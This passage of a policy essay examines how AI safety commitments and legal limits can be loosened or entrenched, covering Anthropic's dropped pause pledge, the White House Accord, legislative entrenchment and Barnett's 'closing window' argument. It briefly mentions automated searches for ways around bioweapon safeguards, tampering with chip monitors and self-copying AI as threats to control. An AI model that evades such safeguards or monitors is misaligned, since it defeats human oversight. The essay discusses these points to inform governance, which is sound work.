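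A pause could also change what governments do. Williams and Freund argue that it would have credibly signaled serious danger and might have pushed others to act. If a company admits high risk in a published report but carries on, the report is unlikely to have the same effect. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting.

Even so, they came to view the change more favourably. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and thought the old rule gave it a reason to avoid admitting that a model had crossed a threshold. They preferred an honest, weaker policy to a strict one that the company wouldn't follow. But the blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders considered the change a broken commitment, and that some had stopped trusting any AI company's safety promises.

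Both views seem partly right. The escape clause means the pledge was never absolute, but Williams and Freund say Anthropic let people believe it was binding and didn't correct them. An outsider who relied on the pledge had no remedy. Even a regulator that punishes companies for deceiving the public would have trouble acting against one that openly changes its policy.

### What outsiders could see and influence

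In place of the lost pledge, Anthropic promised a public report on its models' risks every three to six months and a public list of safety goals. In October it said it had completed one goal, an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) explains that the company compared the system with the results of its own bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to find such weaknesses. It also archives old goals, so outsiders can check whether the company has quietly made one easier, though Anthropic still chooses the goals and judges whether it has met them.

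Version 3.0 requires an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers an extremely capable model and leaves out important information. Anthropic's own leaders and trustees decide whether it does. In April the company let the trust request a review in other cases and gave it the power to approve the reviewers.

According to Anthropic (2026), readers pointed out two unclear passages, and the company clarified both in version 3.1, five weeks after version 3.0. One clarification was that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate, but this does not let anyone else require it to pause.

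Public criticism can also draw a response. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, published a list of reasons to doubt Anthropic that included the lost pledge. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei chose to answer at length, citing the company's support for California's safety law and its delay of Mythos, among other things.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an independent auditor, and put a committee of independent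 directors in charge.

The Accord contains no procedure for amending it. The companies agreed to meet to "establish standards and best practices" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026), so they can largely decide what their promises mean. They also acknowledged that legislators might later turn the steps into law.

Nobody outside the companies enforces the US AI accord. Trump told reporters that the companies "have to self-police", according to ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no single way of testing models. Two companies could therefore pass their audits after very different tests.

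The public can read the Accord but has no right to read the audits, which go to each company's board committee. Journalists can check whether a company has hired an auditor, but not whether the auditor found anything. On 3 December officials and the companies agreed that by 31 December each company should have an auditor and an internal team, and should announce how it will put its controls in place. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

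The best way for other groups to be heard may be through the Super Intelligence Force, a federal body that Trump announced on 4 October. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the force will work with consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups, as well as companies, and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. The report is therefore due by around 1 February. The force can pass on objections to the Accord, but the companies don't have to accept them.

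### How much power has a company handed over?

Companies sometimes consult the public about AI, but it can be hard to tell whether this affects their decisions. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) proposes six "Democracy Levels" that rank how far a company or government has handed a decision to a democratic process. The examples here apply the levels to rules for releasing a model that is good at hacking.

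| Level | What the democratic process does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L0 | Nothing | Executives write the release rules |
| L1 | Informs the decision | A citizens' panel gives advice, and executives use what they like |
| L2 | Writes a decision that stands unless the company changes or vetoes it by a procedure set in advance | The panel writes the rules, and the board can veto them on published grounds |
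| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The panel's rules apply unless they are illegal or technically impossible |
| L4 | Starts automatically and makes a binding decision | Any model that passes a set hacking test triggers a panel |
| L5 | Also decides when and how such processes run | Public bodies that check one another can change the trigger |

A company can be at different levels for different decisions. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding rulings on individual social media posts, which Ovadya and colleagues place at L4, but its advice on general policy is only at L1. The levels measure power, not quality. The Oversight Board was never meant to represent the public, and a binding decision by badly informed people could be worse than good advice. Ovadya and colleagues therefore also assess, among other things, whether participants are representative and informed, and whether the company can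 bind itself.

They think the moral case for handing over a decision is strongest when the decision greatly affects third parties who can't easily opt out. One of their examples is the safety standard a dangerous model must meet before release. On their scale, Anthropic's removal of its pause pledge was at L0.

In 2023, Anthropic consulted the public in a project called Collective Constitutional AI. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked a roughly representative sample of about 1,000 Americans what principles a chatbot should follow. On an online platform, participants submitted 1,127 statements and voted on one another's, casting more than 38,000 votes. Researchers removed duplicates, reworded the most widely supported statements and trained an experimental model on them.

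The result didn't bind Anthropic, but the company later used one of the principles, on respect for disability rights, in training a model it released. Ovadya and colleagues say the project was arguably at L1. They think it could have reached L2 if Anthropic had set criteria in advance for accepting or rejecting principles, and L3 if Anthropic had promised to adopt the result.

The participants also voted without the weeks of evidence and discussion that a citizens' assembly gets. More importantly, Anthropic asked them how a model should behave, not whether to build or release it.

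If a company tried to reach L3 on pausing by promising in its own policy to obey a citizens' panel, its board could remove that promise as easily as Anthropic's board removed its pledge to pause. The promise would need the backing of a law or contract that the board can't change.

### Making a promise harder to withdraw

Legislators can turn voluntary pledges into law. After Anthropic published its first policy, 11 other companies adopted similar ones, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU drew on these policies when writing laws. A legal duty to pause would weaken Anthropic's main reason for dropping its pledge, because it would bind domestic rivals too, though not foreign ones. Anthropic thinks outside bodies should judge the safety arguments of all frontier developers. Williams and Freund reply that, by its own logic, the company should push harder for regulation.

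Companies also try to shape such laws. Anthropic gave Congress a draft bill, which later leaked. Calvin says it would displace significant parts of state law and make it very hard for federal officials to block an AI system. thezvi thought the bill was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing no bill.

Disclosure laws can make a company explain a change. California requires large frontier developers to follow a published safety framework, and to publish any important change and the reasons for it within 30 days. Breaking the framework can cost a developer up to $1 million per violation. But Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, which Calvin calls weaker than its scaling policy. A promise that appears only in the scaling policy may therefore have no legal force. Legislators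 could make every published safety commitment enforceable while it is in effect, and require, say, 60 days' notice before a company loosens one.

Public bodies can get some of this without a new law by writing it into their contracts with AI suppliers. A state university could require its supplier not to weaken its safety policy during the contract, and residents could press the university to do so. But government buyers can also push a company to loosen its limits. In early 2026 the US military demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products.

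Anthropic's stock market listing gives the public another, narrower route. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its stated public purpose against profit. Under Delaware law, shareholders of a listed company can sue to enforce that duty if together they own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At $99 a share, the price HuffPost Greece reported, about 2,000 people with 11 shares each would together qualify. They would probably lose, because courts accept almost any informed decision by directors who have no conflict of interest.

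All of these methods depend on someone finding out that a company has broken its promise, and outsiders can't watch a training run. Anthropic lets employees report breaches of its policy anonymously and promises not to punish them or use contracts to stop them raising safety concerns in public. If a report proves true and serious, the company must tell its board but only "may" tell the public. California's law protects employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic dangers, but mainly those whose job is to manage such risks. Other staff rely on general whistleblower law, which protects people who report lawbreaking but may not protect those who report a broken voluntary promise.

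## How hard should it be to loosen a restriction?

A company's board can withdraw a safety promise on the day it announces the change. Legislators who fear that their successors will repeal a law just as quickly can entrench it, that is, make it harder to change than an ordinary law. They might require a two-thirds majority to repeal it or, as with the Kansas data center bans, a popular vote.

Lobbying is one reason to entrench a limit on AI. Voters pay most attention just after a scare, while companies' interest in removing the limit grows with the money they could make without it. Barnett expects AI companies to gain political power and lobby against restraint, partly because their leaders tend to be the people who believe most in AI's benefits. Another reason is that no later vote can undo a catastrophe. A legislature that expects pressure might therefore sensibly restrict its own power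 to loosen the limit.

### Ulysses and his crew

The philosopher Jon Elster made this idea famous in 1979 with a story from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore any later order to release him. Elster called this precommitment, in which someone who expects to act irrationally makes it impossible in advance. He suggested that some democratic institutions, such as independent central banks, work similarly.

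Elster later decided he had taken the comparison too seriously. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he credits this change of mind to the historian Jens Arup Seip, who had objected that politicians only want to tie other people's hands. Elster finds this too stark, but closer to the truth than the view that constitutions are mainly a way for societies to bind themselves.

A majority that makes its own rule hard to repeal may mainly be binding other people. *Ulises revisitado*, a Spanish translation of an essay by Elster, gives an example. Suppose that 51% of the people writing a constitution want to protect private property but expect to lose their majority. They write the protection into the constitution and require a 67% vote to remove it. This binds the other 49% and everyone who comes later, but hardly binds the 51% themselves. A limit on AI could work the same way. If 218 members of the US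 House passed it and a repeal took two-thirds, 146 members could keep it in place against the wishes of the other 289.

Ulysses also had a crew to hold him to his word, but a society usually has nobody outside it to do this. (Elster makes an exception for international bodies with real power, such as the International Monetary Fund.) An entrenched limit therefore lasts only as long as politicians respect it. Binding people too tightly can backfire. Elster cites Alexis de Tocqueville, who helped draft the French constitution of 1848 and thought it safer to make orderly change easy than to provoke people into changing the government by force.

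*Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (Kis, 2009) sets out and tries to answer further objections from the philosopher Jeremy Waldron. Ulysses knew that the Sirens would cloud his judgement, but citizens who want to loosen a law may simply disagree with those who passed it. A compulsory delay would deal with a moment of panic or temptation and leave majority rule intact. Judges who enforce an abstract principle also have to decide what it means, whereas Ulysses's crew only had to follow a precise order.

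Kis accepts these differences but argues that people can have a reason to bind themselves even if nobody will ever be irrational. People who disagree permanently still need a fixed procedure for making decisions, and they can have a reason to commit to one that is more likely to produce good decisions. This seems right. Someone defending an entrenched limit on AI therefore has to show only that a demanding procedure will get more of these decisions right than a simple vote would, not that future legislators will be irrational.

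*Ulysses Rebound*, a dissertation on the same debate, rejects the assumption that a real commitment has to be self-imposed. If the dissertation is right, Seip's remark doesn't discredit entrenchment, although the people it binds are still owed a reason to accept it.

In *Ulysses Unbound*, the political scientist Pelc (2026) describes a question he asks his graduate students: how do the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust? In the story they can see the island, so they know when it is safe to untie him. With AI, people disagree about whether the danger exists at all, and some of those who want a restriction loosened may have better evidence than those who imposed it.

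### Can one legislature bind the next?

In many countries, legislators can't entrench an ordinary law. According to Posner and Vermeule's *Legislative Entrenchment* (2002), the American rule that one legislature may not bind its successors came from English law. The US Supreme Court applied this rule in 1879, when it held that Ohio could move a county seat even though an earlier legislature had "permanently established" it in the town of Canfield. The usual justification is that each legislature has equal authority, and that voters in 2035 will have as much right to govern themselves as voters in 2027.

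Posner and Vermeule want to abolish the rule that a legislature can't bind its successors. They imagine a law that bans bicycles from a park and can be repealed only by a two-thirds vote. The two-thirds requirement must also apply to its own repeal, or a later majority could remove it first and then repeal the ban. They think such laws can be useful. For instance, a government could borrow more cheaply if lenders knew that a bare majority couldn't cancel the debt.

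They also argue that nobody who accepts sunset clauses can consistently object to entrenchment. Entrenchment stops later legislators from repealing a law in the ordinary way, and a sunset clause stops them from keeping one by doing nothing. But a sunset clause is a much lighter burden, because a majority can keep an expiring law by passing it again, while a majority alone can't repeal an entrenched one.

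Rappaport and McGinnis (2003), in *Symmetric Entrenchment*, defend the traditional rule, partly because without it Congress could in effect amend the Constitution by majority vote. They would normally let a measure require a supermajority for repeal only if passing it had required the same supermajority. A limit that passed with 51% of the vote, for example, couldn't require 67% for repeal. This prevents the trick in Elster's example, and a measure that wins two-thirds of the vote is also less likely to be a mistake.

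Even without special protection, a federal limit on AI would be fairly hard to loosen, because a repeal would usually need 60 senators and the president's signature. A later majority that couldn't repeal an entrenched limit could still undermine it. Congress could refuse to pay for inspectors, much as the legislators in Posner and Vermeule's example could order the park police to ignore cyclists.

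### Powers that outlive the emergency

The strongest historical argument for easy revision comes from the economic historian Robert Higgs. In *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* (2009), he describes what he calls a ratchet, in which government grows in a crisis, shrinks afterwards, and ends up larger than it would otherwise have been. Suppose an index of government power stands at 100 and rises by 1 a year. A crisis pushes it to 130. After ten years it has fallen to 115, but without the crisis it would have been 110.

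Higgs argues that in normal times, interest groups block one another's proposals. In a crisis, the public demands that officials act but has little idea what they should do. Officials turn to plans they already had, and each group may stop opposing the others' plans in exchange for getting its own. He says the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance after the attacks of September 2001, was mostly a collection of powers the Justice Department had long wanted. When the crisis ends, some emergency agencies survive under new names, court rulings remain as precedents, and people have become used to the new powers.

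A serious AI accident could plausibly start the same process. Congress might create a licensing agency within weeks, and afterwards the agency's staff and the auditors it had approved would have jobs to protect. The largest developers might also come to like the licences, because smaller competitors would find them harder to afford. Lobbying can therefore keep a limit in place as well as remove it.

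Higgs's theory doesn't predict that every emergency power will last. He says the ratchet depends on a public that expects government to solve its problems, and the F. A. Hayek Program, a research group sympathetic to his work, also stresses that a crisis alone isn't enough. The federal assault weapons ban and the Section 702 surveillance power both lapsed. The theory is also about how much government grows, so it doesn't show whether the growth was a mistake. Econlib, an economics website, gives the Dodd-Frank financial rules as a recent example of the ratchet, but a rule passed after a banking crisis may survive because banks can still fail.

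Besides trying to change what the public expects in a crisis, Higgs would make emergency measures harder to adopt. That fits Rappaport and McGinnis's proposal better than it fits a sunset clause, which makes a hasty law easier to pass by setting an end date.

Unneeded limits also do harm while they last. If a limit delayed a treatment that would have saved 10,000 lives a year, two extra years of delay would lead to 20,000 deaths that no later vote could reverse. So people who want to loosen restrictions can also argue from irreversibility, although extinction would be far worse because it would also leave no one to make later choices.

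Rigid rules can also fail in an emergency. Elster describes how George Mason hated paper money but wouldn't ban it at the convention that wrote the US Constitution. Mason couldn't foresee every emergency, and he thought such a ban would have made the War of Independence impossible to wage. An unbreakable limit on AI might similarly block a system that people urgently needed to fight a new disease.

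### A simple model of the default

A small calculation, purely as an illustration, shows how these considerations trade off. Suppose a limit on AI reaches a deadline, and let:

- p be the chance that the danger it guards against still exists
- L be the loss if the limit wrongly lapses
- C be the yearly cost of a limit that is no longer needed
- T be the number of years an unneeded limit would linger

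The default matters only if the legislature fails to act. If the limit lapses by default, the expected loss from inaction is pL. If it continues by default, the expected loss is (1 − p)CT. Assuming the legislature is equally likely to fail to act in either case, lapse is the safer default only when (1 − p)CT is greater than pL.

Let L be 1,000, C be 1 and T be 10, so that wrongly lifting the limit is a hundred times worse than keeping it ten years too long.

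| Chance that the danger persists (p) | Expected loss if the limit lapses | Expected loss if it continues | Safer default |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 50 | 9.5 | Continue |
| 0.5% | 5 | 9.95 | Lapse |

The answer changes at a p of CT/(CT + L), or 10/1,010, which is just under 1%.

The value of p is what people dispute. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, how likely AI was to wipe out humanity by 2100. The median specialist said 3% and the median superforecaster 0.38%, and months of debate did little to close the gap. Neither figure estimates p for a particular limit, but using them in this example would give opposite answers. Two sides can use the formula to see why they disagree, but a legislature can't use it to decide which side to believe.

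The assumption that legislatures are as likely to fail to repeal a restriction as to fail to renew one is also doubtful. If Higgs is right, they are worse at repealing old limits than at renewing needed ones. At a p of 5%, lapse would become the safer default if a failure to repeal were more than about 5.3 times as likely as a failure to renew (50 ÷ 9.5). If company lobbying mostly blocks renewals, the case for continuing restrictions by default is stronger.

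L and C are also less stable than they look in the table. As training becomes more efficient, a fixed compute limit prevents less of the danger. If it now prevented only 15% of the loss, the 50 in the table would shrink to 7.5, and letting the limit lapse would be the better choice at 5% too. Tightening the limit might be better still, but the model only compares keeping it with dropping it. C might also rise, since the benefits of more capable AI could grow every year. And if someone treats L as infinite, any p above zero justifies keeping the limit forever, however large C is, which few people would accept for other technologies.

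Finally, the model treats a wrongful lapse as a single loss, but a legislature might notice its mistake and restore the limit in time. L depends heavily on whether it could do so.

### When a choice cannot be made later

In *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, Barnett argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, even if all of them later wanted to restrain it. He has in mind a system like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, which would limit training and monitor chips. He lists fifteen developments that could make such a system impractical or politically impossible, and rates how reversible each would be.

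| Rating | Developments |
| --- | --- |
| Almost impossible to reverse | More efficient training; new methods that make compute limits obsolete; training a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing AI that can run and copy itself without human help |
| Difficult to reverse | Spread of untracked chips; spread of chip production; training across many small sites; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI and support for it; geopolitical change |
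| Reversible | Tampering with chip monitors; company influence; states' refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

His argument depends on the difference between training a model and running it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which are hard to hide, but a small cluster can run the finished model. The largest openly available models are about a terabyte each, which fits on a portable drive. Even if a developer deleted a dangerous model, it couldn't prove to anyone else that no copies remained.

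Suppose a training limit lapses in October because a committee chairman won't schedule a vote. A company then trains a model that the limit would have banned and publishes it in December. In January a new legislature restores the limit by a large majority. Companies can no longer train such models, but thousands of people have already downloaded the first one, and it can't be recalled. Delay can therefore permanently take a decision away from the public, even though nobody voted to give it up.

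This is a good argument about training and publishing models, but it doesn't apply to every restriction. If a duty to publish safety plans lapsed for a year, a legislature could bring it back, though that year's information would be missing. Barnett acknowledges that much of the monitoring he describes matters less for regulation based on legal liability or company reports.

It is much less clear how quickly the window is closing. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model needed 10,000 chips today and nothing else changed, one chip would be enough after about eight years at the slower rate, or a little over two at the faster one. An entrenched training limit wouldn't stop this by itself, because researchers could keep finding more efficient methods by working with smaller models.

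Barnett also argues that governments should act early because nobody can see the points of no return in advance. But the same reasoning would support acting early at any date and at any level of strictness, because the lack of evidence is one of the reasons to act. He partly avoids this problem by asking for measures that stop well short of a halt, such as tracking chips, researching ways to monitor them, requiring companies to report dangerous abilities and talking to China. These are easier to defend under uncertainty than a ban.

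But they may have more drawbacks than he suggests. He would limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and steer them towards renting from large cloud companies. That would make chips easier to track but leave universities and small firms dependent on a few companies, some of which build frontier models themselves. Citizens who want to challenge those companies would have fewer independent experts to turn to.

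A deeper problem is whose choice he wants to preserve. He counts widespread public support for AI development among the developments that could make restraint difficult. That makes sense if the aim is to keep the option open for governments. But if people use AI for years, decide that they like it and vote against a limit, they have made a choice and haven't lost one. The option is lost to the public only if the facts make the limit impossible, or if someone has misled or shut out the voters. (Barnett mentions one AI company that apparently paid for an AI-generated news site attacking its critics.)

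### Between a lapse and a lock

Several designs try to prevent a restriction from being loosened carelessly without making it impossible to change. They differ in who judges whether the danger has passed.

| Design | What happens if nobody acts? | Who judges the evidence? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forced vote without lapse | The limit continues, but legislators must vote on it | Legislators |
| Higher threshold for loosening than for tightening | The limit continues | Legislators, including a minority that can refuse |
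| Evidence-based lifting conditions | The limit continues until someone certifies that the conditions hold | An expert body, or a court if someone disputes its finding |
| Staged relaxation | The limit stays at its current stage | A regulator, using data that mostly comes from developers |

The default matters because legislators may fail to act, and a forced vote addresses that failure. Each legislator can vote on their own estimate of the danger, so they don't have to agree on one. If they split evenly or reject every proposal, the limit stays. This suits cases where letting the limit lapse by mistake would be hard to reverse. A forced vote won't help much if legislators follow their party without reading the evidence, but voters will at least know how they voted.

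Anyone who makes a restriction harder to loosen than to tighten assumes they already know that loosening it by mistake is worse than tightening it by mistake. Elster gives a precedent from constitutions in Romania and Hungary, which let legislators extend certain rights but never restrict them. A law on AI could be milder, requiring 50% of votes plus one to tighten a training limit and 60% to loosen it.

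If tightening a limit takes a bare majority but loosening it takes 60%, the limit can end up stricter than most legislators want. Suppose 60 of 100 legislators set the limit at 10^26 operations, and later a bare majority of 51 lowers it to 10^25. After an election, 55 want to go back to 10^26 but need 60. A few such swings could leave a very strict limit that most legislators had opposed for years. If Rappaport and McGinnis's test were applied to each change, the 60% requirement would protect only the level that 60% had approved, so a bare majority could return the limit to 10^26.

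A delay can protect a limit without giving a minority a veto. In Sweden, two successive parliaments have to pass a constitutional amendment, so voters get an election between the votes. A legislature could require this for loosening an AI limit but allow tightening at once. Voters would then have the final say, which answers Waldron's worry about panic without treating later majorities as irrational. But an election can be years away, and people who need whatever the limit blocks would have to wait until then.

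Conditions for lifting a restriction sound more scientific, but they still require judgment. If a law ends a limit once developers can show that a model won't help anyone make a biological weapon, someone has to decide what counts as showing it. Barnett writes that researchers struggle to translate test scores into a level of risk, so clear red lines are hard to set. A precise condition may therefore measure the wrong thing, and a vague one leaves the decision to whoever interprets it. The whaling moratorium also stayed in place after scientists had done much of the work it called for.

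Elster discusses a similar problem with central banks. A fixed rule for the money supply would be too rigid, so a constitution can set a goal and leave the judgement to an independent board. The board may then become too rigid, or care more about its reputation among other central bankers than about the public. Elster's remedy is to let a supermajority of legislators dismiss it. An AI commission could work the same way, with a duty to publish its reasons and a deadline for answering anyone who presents new evidence. Without that deadline, it could keep a limit for ever by never declaring the evidence sufficient.

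Staged relaxation means loosening a restriction in steps and gathering evidence at each one. A regulator might raise a training limit from 10^26 to 3 × 10^26 operations, monitor the effects for a year, and then decide whether to raise it to 10^27. This assumes that dangers will appear gradually and that the regulator can reverse a step. Neither is certain. For example, a model trained under the higher limit may still exist after the regulator restores the lower one.

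Loosening a restriction in stages would be safer if the stages that are easiest to undo came first. A developer could first run a new model only inside a secure facility, then offer it over the internet to a few vetted users, and then to everyone. Publishing the model's files would come last, because nobody can undo that. The regulator would need its own access to test results and incident reports throughout. Otherwise the company asking to move to the next stage would also be the main judge of whether the last one had gone well.
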